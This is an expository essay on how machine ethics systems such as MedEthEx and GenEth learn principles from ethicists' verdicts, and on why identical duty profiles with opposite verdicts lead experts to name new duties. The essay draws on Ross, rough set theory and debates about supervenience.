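# Identical Duty Profiles, Opposite Verdicts: How Machine Ethics Systems Get Experts to Name New Duties

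## Duties, duty profiles and dilemmas that look the same

Machine ethics studies how machines ought to behave, as distinct from how people ought to use them. Some programs in the field take experts' moral judgements on particular cases and work out a general rule that fits them. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have built several such programs. The most general is GenEth, a "general ethical dilemma analyzer". It represents a dilemma as a short row of numbers that records how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty on a list. Sometimes two dilemmas have the same numbers even though the experts judge them differently.

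*GENETH* (Anderson and Anderson, 2013) describes two dilemmas that have the same duty profiles but different right answers. In both, a machine reminds a patient to take a medicine that would make the patient slightly more comfortable, and it must then decide whether to notify a human overseer. In the first dilemma the patient does not want to take the medicine, and in the second the patient does not respond. The ethicist judged that the machine should notify the overseer only in the second. At that stage the program had three duties: to minimise harm, to maximise benefit and to respect the patient's autonomy. In that order, notifying scored 0, +1, −1 in both dilemmas, and not notifying scored 0, −1, +1. A rule that takes only these six numbers as input cannot give both answers.

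Two cases with the same scores and opposite judgements form a contradictory pair. When GenEth detects one, it prompts the ethicist to review both cases and either change a judgement, use a finer scale for one of the duties, or name something ethically relevant that the description left out. The last two remedies are called representation revisions because they change the program's vocabulary for describing cases, not just the rule it has learned.

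### Ross's duties and the four biomedical principles

The idea of scoring actions on several duties at once comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) argued against both Kant, for whom some duties allow no exception, and the utilitarians of the day, who recognised only the duty to produce as much good as possible. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Ross thought that breaking it is right because the duty to relieve distress is weightier in those circumstances, not because breaking it produces more good. If keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, one ought to keep the promise, and a theory that counts only the good produced cannot explain why.

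A prima facie duty is a duty that binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. The Latin means "at first sight", and Ross apologised for the term because it suggests an appearance that might be illusory. But a promise is still a reason to do what was promised, even when the duty to help accident victims outweighs it.

Ross suggested seven such duties, without claiming that the list was complete. Two rest on a person's own earlier acts: fidelity, the duty to keep promises, including the implicit promise not to lie, and reparation, the duty to make up for past wrongs. Gratitude rests on services others have done for that person. Justice is the duty to prevent or upset a distribution of happiness that does not match what people deserve. Beneficence is the duty to improve other people's virtue, intelligence or pleasure, and self-improvement is the duty to improve one's own virtue or intelligence.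 The last is non-maleficence, the duty not to injure others. Ross held that it is distinct from beneficence and more binding, since it is not in general justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive.

Later summaries draw some of these boundaries differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, for example, counts one's own health, security and happiness as part of self-improvement. The difference matters a good deal to anyone who has to assign the duty a number, though hardly at all to someone reading Ross for the general idea.

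Ross had no formula for resolving conflicts between duties. He held that one studies the situation until one forms a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing, and that this opinion remains fallible. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing by declaring the convenient duty the important one. They wanted a principle that settles such conflicts as ethicists would, and they proposed to extract it by machine from cases on which ethicists already agree.

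For a first trial they used a shorter list than Ross's. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles for medicine: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. All but respect for autonomy are also on Ross's list, and its addition reflects medicine's move away from doctors deciding on their patients' behalf. A patient's decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the medical situation and the consequences of going without treatment, and is free enough of outside pressures such as lack of money and inner ones such as pain or irrational fear.

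### From a refusal to a duty profile

A doctor recommends an antibiotic that will probably prevent complications that would not be severe. The patient, whose long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication, understands the consequences of refusing and refuses. Should the doctor accept the decision or try to change the patient's mind? *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, a 2009 article by Anderson and Anderson in Philosophy Now, uses this case to show how their scoring works.

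An ethically relevant feature is an aspect of an action that counts for or against it. Here the features are harm to the patient, benefit to the patient and respect for the patient's autonomy. Each feature creates a duty to minimise or maximise it. The degree is a whole number that measures how strongly an action satisfies or violates the duty: +2 for strong satisfaction, +1 for weaker satisfaction, 0 if the duty is not involved, −1 for a weaker violation and −2 for a strong one. If the duty is to minimise a feature, the sign flips, so an action involving some harm gets −1 on nonmaleficence.

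| | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Differential (accept minus try again) | +3 | −2 | −2 |

The six degrees in the first two rows are the case's duty profile. A differential is one action's degree on a duty minus the other action's. In the third row, the differential for autonomy favours accepting, and those for the other two duties favour trying again. The verdict is the expert's judgement of which action is ethically preferable, which in this case is accepting. Because the verdict is not part of the profile, two cases can have the same profile but different verdicts.

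The table leaves out many details of the case. The patient's religion affects only the +2 for autonomy, so a patient with an equally settled secular objection to drugs would get the same six numbers. This is usually an advantage. A rule that treated the two refusals differently because one was religious would be worse, and a system could not learn anything general without discarding some detail of this kind.

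### MedEthEx: three duties and eighteen profiles

The 2006 program MedEthEx (Medical Ethics Expert) applied this scheme. The same group had already written W.D., which followed Ross's own theory (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*). MedEthEx was narrower and dealt with a single type of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment and the health worker must accept the refusal or try again. It used three of the four biomedical principles, leaving out justice.

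There are 18 possible duty profiles. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy, because it questions the patient's decision without forcing treatment. Accepting scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not, so autonomy has two possibilities. The harm at stake is nil, moderate or severe, and one action would prevent whatever harm the other would allow, so nonmaleficence has three possibilities. Beneficence has three for the same reason, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 profiles.

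Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the eighteen. The degrees below are in the order autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence.

| Training case | Accept | Try again | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, on religious grounds, an antibiotic for a probably fatal infection | +2, −2, −2 | −1, +2, +2 | Accept |
| Refuses relief for the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about the drug | +1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, +1 | Accept |
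| Refuses chemotherapy that would add some months of life, in the false belief that the cancer is gone | +1, −1, −1 | −1, +1, +1 | Try again |
| Refuses, out of depression, simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth | +1, 0, −2 | −1, 0, +2 | Try again |

The program used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. Swapping the two actions in each training case supplied the negative examples. What the program learned is a principle, meaning a rule that says, from the differentials, when one action is preferable to another. Write Δa, Δn and Δb for the first action's degree minus the second's on autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence. The first action is preferable if at least one of these lines holds:

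- Δa ≥ 3
- Δa ≥ −1, Δn ≥ −1 and Δb ≥ −3
- Δa ≥ −2 and Δn ≥ 1
- Δa ≥ −2 and Δb ≥ 3

The mild antibiotic case passes on the first line because accepting the refusal has a differential of +3 on autonomy. The chemotherapy case passes on the third line with "try again" as the first action, which has differentials of −2, +2 and +2. In words, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence.

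The researchers report that this principle gave the right answer in all fourteen remaining cases and that no one had stated it explicitly before. But the answers counted as right, like the training verdicts, came from a discussion of similar cases by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the views of the project's own ethicist. The result therefore shows that those judgements follow a compact pattern, but it is not independent evidence that the pattern is correct.

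### What a fixed list cannot tell apart

A principle of this kind is a function from profiles to verdicts, so if two dilemmas have the same profile, it must return the same verdict for both, either "accept" or "try again". With eighteen profiles, MedEthEx could distinguish at most eighteen kinds of dilemma, however many different patients and illnesses people described to it. More training cases or a better learning algorithm would not change this limit.

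The mild antibiotic and chemotherapy cases above have opposite verdicts, but their profiles differ in only one number. Accepting scores +2 on autonomy in the antibiotic case and +1 in the chemotherapy case. If the designers had recorded only whether an action respects autonomy, and not how much, the two cases would have been a contradictory pair.

Finer degrees would not distinguish every pair of cases. Suppose two patients refuse the same antibiotic for the same considered reasons, but only one has an infection that will spread to others on the ward. MedEthEx's scale for nonmaleficence covers harm to the patient, so both refusals get the same profile. An ethicist who thinks the doctor should contest the contagious patient's refusal but accept the other's has no way to express this in the program, because no number in the profile represents harm to other people.

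In their 2009 article, Anderson and Anderson made this limit the basis of a method. They wrote that whenever ethicists recommend different actions in two dilemmas that appear to have the same profile, the machine will need new features, extra duties or a wider range of degrees. Either one dilemma has an ethically relevant feature that the other lacks and nobody has yet identified, or the existing scale is too coarse. They therefore planned to have the machine start without a particular list of duties, assuming only that a dilemma involves at least one, and build up the rest in conversation with ethicists. They expected to need several duties, but if one turned out to be enough, it would be absolute.

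The plan reappears in the subtitle of *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011), which refers to learning features, duties and principles "through a dialogue with ethicists". The Andersons carried it out with GenEth, which they developed in publications from 2013 to 2018. The earlier programs had assumed particular duties and ranges of degrees, which, Anderson and Anderson wrote in 2013, biased the learning towards them. GenEth starts with no duties and adds one when an ethicist names the feature behind it. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes the resulting representation as "dynamic" because the number of features and their ranges grow and shrink to suit the cases entered so far. A case is still a choice between two actions, though, and whatever the ethicist names must still take the form of a feature with a whole-number degree.

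### Whose verdicts count

The experts are ethicists, and the Andersons want verdicts on which ethicists agree, partly because a program that generalises from verdicts can learn a principle only as far as those verdicts are consistent. They began with medicine partly because years of argument over actual cases have produced more agreement there than in other parts of applied ethics.

Ordinary behaviour is not an adequate substitute. Susan Leigh Anderson says in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) that people are prone to unethical behaviour and that designers of autonomous machines can do better than copy it.

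The 2009 article gives several replies to the worry that ethicists agree on little. Disputes over issues such as abortion draw attention away from the many questions that people have settled, such as the wrongness of slavery. Laying out a contested dilemma feature by feature may resolve it, and will at least show what the disagreement is about. Where no consensus exists, machines should probably not act, even if that rules out some uses people would like. In 2014 Anderson and Anderson said more firmly that machines must not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They added that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another.

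The restriction is a sensible safety rule, and contradictory pairs also depend on it. If two ethicists with different views each supply one of the verdicts, the clash may simply reflect their disagreement. It points to a gap in the description only if the same body of opinion supports both verdicts.

To get a rough measure of agreement, the Andersons' 2014 paper put 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists and compared their answers with GenEth's. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time; without that person the figure is 95 of 112, about 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were cases on which GenEth had trained. The ethicists disagreed with it most on treatment refusal, the dilemma for which the Andersons had built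 MedEthEx.

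## Detecting a contradictory pair

GenEth checks for contradictions every time an ethicist enters a case. The Andersons first tried the program on the medication reminder, where the choice is whether to notify the overseer. The ethicist types in the dilemma and its two possible actions, then adds example cases one at a time. Before the first case, the program's principle treats all actions as equally preferable.

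### From a case to a row of differentials

In the first example, case A, the patient refuses a medicine and will be harmed without it. The ethicist's verdict is to notify the overseer, because not notifying involves harm.

GenEth proposes a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the preferred action or absent from the other one, and a duty to minimise it if it is absent from the preferred action or present in the other one. Harm is present in the action the ethicist rejected, so GenEth proposes a duty to minimise harm, and the ethicist confirms it. The program begins with the smallest range of degrees, −1 to +1, and gives +1 to notifying and −1 to not notifying.

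The program then reduces the case to its differentials by subtracting the other action's score on each duty from the preferred action's score. While harm is the only duty, case A's differential is 1 − (−1) = 2. Anderson and Anderson do the same subtraction with two duties, harm and autonomy, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. Notifying scores (+1, −1), because it prevents harm but goes against the patient's wishes, and not notifying scores (−1, +1). Notifying is the preferred action, so the case is (2, −2), meaning that notifying does two degrees better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy.

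GenEth also swaps the two actions in each case, as MedEthEx did, and stores the mirror image, here (−2, 2), as a negative case.

### Learning by raising lower bounds

A GenEth principle, like the one MedEthEx learned, is a set of alternatives, each a list of lower bounds on the differentials. The principle covers a pair of actions, and so counts the first as preferable, if the pair meets every bound in at least one alternative. There are no upper bounds, which builds in the assumption that doing better on a duty never counts against an action.

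GenEth starts with one alternative whose bounds are as low as possible, so it covers every case, positive or negative. It then raises the bounds until the alternative covers no negative case. If this also excludes some positive cases, GenEth adds another alternative and raises its bounds in the same way. It repeats this until the principle covers all the positive cases and none of the negative ones.

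With only the harm duty and case A, the bound starts at −2, which admits both case A (a differential of 2) and its mirror image (−2). Raising the bound to −1 excludes the mirror image, and learning stops. This bound is very permissive, since two actions that do equally well on harm have a differential of 0 and still meet it. The Andersons therefore call a principle's answers on untested cases provisional.

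A principle can fit every case so far and still give a bad answer on the next. The Andersons' other main example shows this with a car that can take over from its driver. The duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. After four cases, one alternative in the learned principle required a differential of at least −1 on lane-keeping, at least −1 on autonomy and at least −3 on harm to people.

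In the sixth case, someone is in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake. Leaving the driver in control has differentials of 0, +2 and −2 on those three duties. This meets all three bounds, so the four-case principle would have left the driver in control, but the ethicist's verdict was to take control. The principle that GenEth learned from all six cases requires at least −1 on harm to people, which gives the right answer. GenEth corrected this error with the duties and degrees it already had, but no choice of bounds can resolve a contradiction.

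New vocabulary can come from the details of a case rather than from a contradiction. In the driving example, the third case introduced the speed limit and harm to people because it involved a driver speeding to hospital with a passenger.

### Three medication cases

After case A, GenEth requests a case in which not notifying is the better action. The ethicist offers case B, in which a patient refuses a medicine that would bring only a little extra comfort, and the machine should not notify.

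The ethicist names benefit as the relevant feature. Benefit is absent from the preferred action, so GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and GenEth instead records a duty to maximise benefit, with +1 for notifying and −1 for not notifying. The differential for benefit is now −1 − 1 = −2, so the preferred action does worse on the only duty the case involves.

GenEth does not accept a case like this, because an action cannot be preferable unless it does better on at least one duty. A wider range of degrees would not help, since the benefit differential stays negative as long as benefit favours notifying. If notifying scored +2 and not notifying scored −2, for example, the differential would be −4. The program therefore prompts the ethicist for another feature that is present in not notifying and makes it preferable. The ethicist names respect for the patient's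 autonomy, with +1 for not notifying and −1 for notifying. In the order harm, benefit, autonomy, case B is now (0, −2, 2).

The program's mistaken proposal had already pointed to the problem. When the ethicist rejects the direction GenEth has inferred for a new duty, the Andersons take this as a sign that the case needs a fuller description. Here, the only feature in the description favoured the action the ethicist had rejected.

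Naming autonomy also changes case A. GenEth prompts the ethicist to reconsider that case, and the ethicist gives notifying −1 on autonomy there as well, since the patient refused. Case A becomes (2, 0, −2). From cases A and B and their mirror images, the program learns that notifying is preferable to not notifying, or the reverse, if the first action meets either of these conditions:

- its differential on harm is at least 1
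- its differential on harm is at least −1 and its differential on autonomy is at least −1

Benefit does not appear in this principle, so GenEth requests a case in which the preferred action does better on benefit, and the ethicist supplies case C. In this case, the medicine would eliminate debilitating symptoms, but the patient does not want it at that time, and the machine should notify. The ethicist first scores the case on the existing scale.

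| Case | Situation | Verdict | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal will lead to harm | Notify | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| B | Refusal forgoes a small benefit | Do not notify | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| C, as first scored | Refusal forgoes a considerable benefit | Notify | 0 | 2 | −2 |

In both B and C, notifying scores (0, +1, −1) and not notifying scores (0, −1, +1). The duty profiles are identical, but the rows in the table have opposite signs because the subtraction always starts from the preferred action. Case C is therefore the mirror image of case B, so the principle must cover (0, 2, −2) to fit case C and must not cover it to fit case B. GenEth reports the contradiction, which the ethicist later resolves by widening the scale for benefit.

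### How GenEth looks for contradictions

GenEth's request for a case with more benefit on the side of the preferred action made this clash likely. If the patient refuses, no harm is involved, and the right action is to notify, then on a scale from −1 to +1 the only row that meets the request with the largest possible difference in benefit is (0, 2, −2), the mirror image of case B. The ethicist could have avoided the contradiction only by bringing in harm or describing a different kind of patient.

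The program deliberately searches for contradictions because they show where its description of cases is too coarse. A case that agrees with the principle leaves even a coarse description unchanged. The program therefore requests cases whose verdict is the opposite of an existing case's, cases with the same features and degrees as an existing case but a different verdict, and cases involving duties or combinations of duties missing from the current principle.

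However, GenEth can request a case about benefit only because benefit is already on its list. It cannot request a case about the risk of infecting other patients if nobody has mentioned infection. It can still request any case that contradicts an earlier one, but the ethicist then has to think of one without a hint.

### A general test for conflict

A set of cases can defeat a principle through identical profiles with opposite verdicts or in other ways, and a single condition covers them all. This condition follows from the Andersons' definition of a principle but is not their own result.

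Write each case as its row of differentials, with the preferred action first. Say that a principle fits the cases if it covers every one of them and none of their mirror images. Then:

**A principle made of lower bounds fits all the cases if and only if no two cases c and c′, which may be the same case, have c + c′ ≤ 0 on every duty.**

Suppose first that there is such a pair, so −c′ is at least as high as c on every duty. A principle that fits must have an alternative whose bounds c meets. Then −c′ meets those bounds too, so the principle covers it. But −c′ is the mirror image of c′, and the principle must not cover that mirror image, so no principle fits.

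If there is no such pair, we can build a principle that fits by giving each case its own alternative, with the case's differentials as the lower bounds. Every case meets its own bounds, so the principle covers every case. The alternative for c covers the mirror image of c′ only if −c′ ≥ c on every duty, which is the same as c + c′ ≤ 0 on every duty. No pair meets this condition, so the principle covers no mirror image.

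The test takes n(n + 1)/2 additions for n cases. The six driving cases need 21, and each sum is positive on at least one duty. This is consistent with GenEth's result, a learned principle with five alternatives that fits all six cases.

The test explains both failures in the medication example. Before the ethicist named autonomy, case B was (0, −2) on harm and benefit. Adding it to itself gives (0, −4), which has no positive value, so the case was unusable on its own. Cases B and C add up to (0, 0, 0), as any two cases with identical profiles and opposite verdicts always do.

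The third kind of conflict is harder to see. Suppose the ethicist adds a case D, in which the medicine would prevent the same harm as in case A and also bring a small benefit. The patient refuses it, and this time the ethicist's verdict is not to notify. Case D's profile is (−2, −2, 2). It passes GenEth's check on single cases because the preferred action does better on autonomy. It also differs from case A's profile, since case A involves no benefit. But the two profiles add up to (0, −2, 0), so no principle can fit both cases.

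In words, the machine should notify the overseer when the medicine prevents harm, but not when the medicine prevents the same harm and also does some good. The ethicist may have a reason for this, but it can't come from the three duties. Anderson and Anderson describe a contradiction as a clash between cases with the same features to the same degree, so a check based on their description would miss the conflict between A and D. GenEth's learner still couldn't find a principle, because any bounds that admit (2, 0, −2) also admit (2, 2, −2), the mirror image of case D.

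### Conflicts that depend on the form of the principle

A program may fail to fit the cases because of its duties or because of the kind of rule it is designed to learn. One kind of rule gives each duty a fixed positive weight and selects the action with the higher weighted total. Anderson and Anderson cite their earlier proof that such weights cannot capture how the duties interact, and two of the MedEthEx training cases are enough to show why.

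Let the weights for autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence be a, n and b. In the chemotherapy case, trying again is preferable, with differentials of −2, 2 and 2, so n + b must exceed a. In the case of the probably fatal infection, accepting the refusal is preferable, with differentials of 3, −4 and −4, so 3a must exceed 4(n + b). No positive weights satisfy both conditions. But the profiles differ, the cases pass the general test, and the lower-bound principle that MedEthEx learned fits both. A more flexible kind of rule therefore removes the conflict without the ethicist having to name a new duty.

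Cases A and D are harder to reconcile. The first half of the proof uses lower bounds only to ensure that doing better on a duty never makes an action less preferable. Any rule with this property, whatever its form, cannot fit both cases. To fit both, a rule would have to allow an added benefit to turn the better action into the worse one.

Cases B and C, as first scored, have the same profile, so no rule based only on profiles, whatever its form, can fit both verdicts. A contradictory pair is therefore much better evidence of a gap in the description than a general failure to find a principle, which might only mean that the program was searching for the wrong kind of principle.

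### What subtraction hides

The ethicist enters degrees, but the test compares only the differentials, which are calculated by subtracting one degree from another. Degrees of +2 and 0 give a differential of 2, and so do degrees of +1 and −1. The learner therefore can't always distinguish between two cases that were entered with different degrees.

In the first driving case, a driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead. Both actions score +1 on preventing a collision and −1 on staying in lane, so the only nonzero differential is the +2 for respecting the driver's autonomy. A driver who stays in lane on an empty road would get the same row. The car should leave both drivers alone, so the identical rows don't create a contradiction.

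Relying on differentials could go wrong when collisions differ in severity. In the fourth driving case, a bale of hay lies in the road and another vehicle is close behind. Taking control scores −1 on preventing a collision and leaving the driver in control scores −2, a differential of 1. The same differential can arise in two simpler cases where only collisions and the driver's autonomy matter. In one, taking control would reduce a serious crash to a minor one, scoring −1 instead of −2. In the other, it would prevent a minor scrape, scoring 0 instead of −1. Both cases have differentials of 1 for collisions and −2 for autonomy. An ethicist might want the car to take control before a serious crash but leave the driver in control when the risk is only a scrape, and no principle based on differentials could give both answers.

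This is a false match because the degrees already distinguish the two cases. Asking the ethicist for a new duty would be the wrong remedy. Letting the principle use the degrees themselves, as well as the differences between them, would be enough. A program can detect the problem by comparing the original profiles before it prompts the ethicist.

False matches cannot arise in MedEthEx. Its scores for harm and benefit mirror each other, and its autonomy score for trying again never varies, so the differentials are enough to recover all six degrees. The medication reminder has the same symmetry in cases A, B and C. False matches become possible when the two actions' scores can vary independently, as in the driving example.

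### The same problem in rough set theory

Researchers who study data tables encountered the problem of identical descriptions well before GenEth. In 1982 the computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced rough set theory, which deals with objects that are indistinguishable on the available information. In *Rough sets theory for multicriteria decision analysis*, Greco, Matarazzo and Slowinski explain the theory and extend it to decisions with several criteria.

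In Pawlak's version, two objects are indiscernible if they have the same value on every recorded attribute. This divides the table into blocks of indiscernible objects. The lower approximation of a class consists of the blocks that lie wholly inside it, and the upper approximation consists of the blocks that contain at least one of its members. The objects in the upper approximation but not the lower one form the boundary, and the recorded attributes are not enough to determine whether they belong to the class.

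The medication cases fit this scheme if the duty profile is the description and the verdict is the class. Case A is alone in its block. Cases B and C, as first scored, share a block but have different verdicts. For the class of cases in which the machine should notify, the lower approximation contains only A, the upper approximation contains all three cases, and the boundary contains B and C. Rough set theory also uses the share of objects outside any boundary to measure how well a description separates the classes. Here that share is one in three. GenEth reports that two cases clash, but not what proportion of all the cases its current duties can handle.

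Pawlak's version would miss the conflict between A and D for the same reason that a check for identical profiles does. Greco and colleagues illustrate this with two firms that are alike except that one has less debt relative to its assets. If an analyst judges that firm to be at greater risk of bankruptcy, the judgments are inconsistent, but a test for indiscernibility doesn't detect this because the firms' descriptions differ. In another example, a student with marks at least as good as a classmate's in every subject gets a worse overall rating.

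They replace indiscernibility with dominance. One object dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion, and an inconsistency arises when the dominating object is assigned to a worse class. The general test above applies the same idea to pairs of actions. If c + c′ ≤ 0, the case for an action the ethicist rejected in one dilemma is at least as strong, on every duty, as the case for an action the ethicist preferred in another.

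*Rough approximation of a preference relation by dominance relations*, by Greco, Matarazzo and Slowinski, comes even closer to GenEth's format. Each row of its table is almost a GenEth case, with criteria in place of duties. The row describes a pair of actions by how strongly one is preferable to the other on each criterion, and gives an overall preference between them.

The closest published result to the general test is a theorem in *Axiomatization of utility, outranking and decision rule preference models for multiple-criteria classification* (Slowinski, Greco and Matarazzo, 2002). It concerns rules of the form "if these criteria are at least this good, the object belongs to at least this class", which are lower bounds like GenEth's. Such rules can reproduce a classification if and only if it has a "cancellation property", meaning that if two objects exchange their values on one criterion,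 they cannot both end up in a worse class than before. The theorem also shows that a classification has this property if and only if it can be reproduced by a scoring function whose score never falls as a criterion improves.

That theorem covers every possible combination of values and uses the classification itself to determine which values on a criterion are better. The test for GenEth needs only the cases entered so far. It takes the order of the degrees as given, because the ethicist has already confirmed whether to maximise or minimise each feature.

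The two approaches differ most in how they handle an inconsistency once they find it. Greco and colleagues argue against treating inconsistencies as mere error or noise, and attribute them to criteria that are too coarse and to hesitation by the decision maker. They keep the inconsistent examples and derive approximate rules from them, such as that a student with certain marks is either good or bad. For cases B and C, the equivalent rule would be that the machine should either notify or not notify.

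Such a rule may be useful to a person who wants advice, since it shows which cases the criteria can't decide, but it would be much less useful in a robot. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a robot that ranks its possible actions by the learned principle and may carry out any that tie for first place. If the robot treated notifying and not notifying as tied in both B and C, it could choose the wrong action in either case, even though the ethicist had a clear verdict on both. GenEth therefore requires the ethicist to resolve the contradiction before it learns a new principle. This puts some pressure on the ethicist to come up with a difference between the cases, whereas an approximate rule can leave the question open until someone finds a good one.

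## What a contradictory pair proves

GenEth can reasonably require the ethicist to find a difference between two cases only if one exists. In 2014, Anderson and Anderson claimed only that a difference must exist if both verdicts are correct.

Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other respect.
2. Both verdicts are correct.
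3. Both verdicts are strict preferences, so the ethicist thinks one action is better and isn't just picking between equally good ones.
4. The ethicist filled in both duty profiles correctly.

The conclusion is that the situations differ in some morally relevant respect that the profiles do not record.

The difference between the two cases need not be a new feature. Cases B and C of the medication reminder differed in how much benefit the medicine would bring, and a wider scale was enough to record that.

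A contradictory pair does not by itself prove that a new duty is needed. If two cases can differ morally only when they also differ in some other way, the pair shows that at least one verdict is wrong or isn't a strict preference, that a profile contains a mistake, or that a relevant difference is missing from the profiles. GenEth's prompt has no option for saying that the two actions are equally good.

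### No moral difference without some other difference

Philosophers call the first premise supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates it with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible for a second embezzlement to be right if it matches the first in the sum, the method, the customers' trust, what the manager did with the money and all the consequences.

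The British philosopher R. M. Hare brought the term "supervenience" into ethics in 1952. He said nobody can consistently call St Francis a good man and also say that another man, who behaved the same way in the same circumstances, might have differed from him only in not being good. In *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism*, Väyrynen (2016) points out that defenders of almost every theory about the nature of morality try to accommodate this idea.

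The "other respect" is harder to specify. If it can be any difference, the premise is trivial, because a moral difference is itself a difference. An ethicist could then explain cases B and C by saying that notifying is right in C and wrong in B, which only repeats the verdicts. Some philosophers therefore allow only differences in natural facts, while others allow any non-moral difference, and both restrictions have problems. The dispute hardly affects a medication reminder, since the patient's symptoms, wishes and words count as suitable facts on any of these views.

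The argument needs a fairly strong form of supervenience, because ethicists often make up the cases they enter. The weak form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, compares things only within a single possible world, meaning one complete way things might have been. It allows the right act to always be the one that produces the most happiness in one world, and the one that satisfies Kant's categorical imperative in another. Two imagined cases from different worlds could then match in every other respect and still have opposite verdicts. The strong form rules this out by comparing things across all possible worlds. Väyrynen defends it by asking what difference it could make whether a duplicate of St Francis was real or merely possible.

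GenEth relies on a still stronger claim. Anderson and Anderson write that actions in its representation are "characterized solely" by the degrees of the ethically relevant features they involve, which amounts to saying that the verdict supervenes on the duty profile. A contradictory pair that meets all the premises is a counterexample to this claim for the current list of duties and degrees. It does not count against the much weaker claim that the verdict supervenes on the whole situation.

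### Universalizability and the wrong kind of difference

Hare's related thesis, universalizability, is that anyone who judges an action right must, to be consistent, judge any action exactly like it right as well. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) maintained that this is a point of logic from which no substantive moral conclusion follows. It does not determine which of two conflicting verdicts an ethicist should give up.

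The paper provides a version of the argument that works even if the verdicts are mistaken. An ethicist who sincerely holds both verdicts and stands by both profiles must think the cases differ in some relevant way. This conclusion is weaker, since the ethicist may be wrong about the difference, and it applies only when the same person holds both verdicts.

Hare's thesis prevents the ethicist from explaining the difference just by saying that Mr Green was the patient in one case and Mrs Brown in the other. Moral judgements must describe a situation in universal terms, which, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *R. M. Hare*, rules out proper names but allows definite descriptions. "The patient who asked yesterday not to be disturbed" is acceptable because someone else could fit the description.

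The profile *Richard Hare* gives the example of someone who thinks it wrong for you to break a promise to them, but not wrong for them to break the same promise to you in exactly the same situation with the roles reversed. The two cases differ only in who breaks the promise to whom, and that can't justify the exception.

The same restriction applies to supervenience. Most properties are repeatable, meaning that different individuals can have them. Being frightened of hospitals is repeatable, but being Mrs Brown is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral properties plausibly supervene on repeatable ones. If Mrs Brown's fear of hospitals explains the second verdict, it should also count for anyone else with the same fear in the same circumstances.

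### Captain Vere's decision

Peter Winch (1965), in *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements*, argued that some moral judgements do not extend to other people in this way. He was criticising Henry Sidgwick, who held that a person who judges an action right for himself implicitly judges it right for anyone whose nature and circumstances are the same in the important respects. Winch thought that this overlooked the judgements people make about what they themselves ought to do when they are about to act.

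The example comes from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. Budd, a young sailor falsely accused of plotting mutiny, strikes and kills his accuser. Captain Vere believes Budd is morally innocent but that naval law requires his death, and he presses the court-martial to convict. Winch concluded that he, in Vere's position, could not have condemned Budd, but he did not infer that Vere was wrong. If both are right, the same action in the same situation is right for one man and not for the other.

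One reply is that the two men differ in more than their identity. Bessemans (2012), in *Universalizability in Moral Judgments*, agrees with Winch that the agent's character matters but denies that this is an exception to universalizability. Differences between agents can justify different judgements when they are relevant to the situation, and a bystander can accept that Vere did right while admitting that he himself would have acted differently. On this view, what is right for Vere is right for anyone with his character in his circumstances.

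Lilian Alweiss (2003), in *On Moral Dilemmas*, disputes Winch's reading of the examples. Alweiss thinks they show that people face moral dilemmas only where moral theory provides no answer, so the examples cannot show that moral problems are independent of theory. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* (2006) defends Winch's argument and maintains that nobody has refuted it.

Bessemans's reply seems good enough to save the premise, but the more of Vere's character the description includes, the fewer people it fits, until the principle applies only to Vere and his exact duplicates. Leo Zaibert (2021), in *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking*, concludes that the principle of treating like cases alike survives challenges of this sort, but that its survival is "neither an unqualified victory nor an inspiring result".

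In any case, Winch's objection has little force against GenEth. It concerns what people decide for themselves, whereas GenEth's ethicist decides what a machine should do. The agent in cases B and C is also the same machine, so a difference between agents cannot explain the opposite verdicts. The objection has more force against an adviser such as MedEthEx, whose users are individual doctors. Two conscientious doctors might respond differently to the same refusal, each believing the other had also done right.

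### Ties and options on a par

Suppose a rescue robot can reach only one of two trapped people, who are equally badly hurt and equally easy to save. An ethicist who sends it to the person on the left in one case and the person on the right in an identical case has not made contradictory judgments. Neither rescue is better than the other, so the different choices are compatible with the moral facts being the same in both cases.

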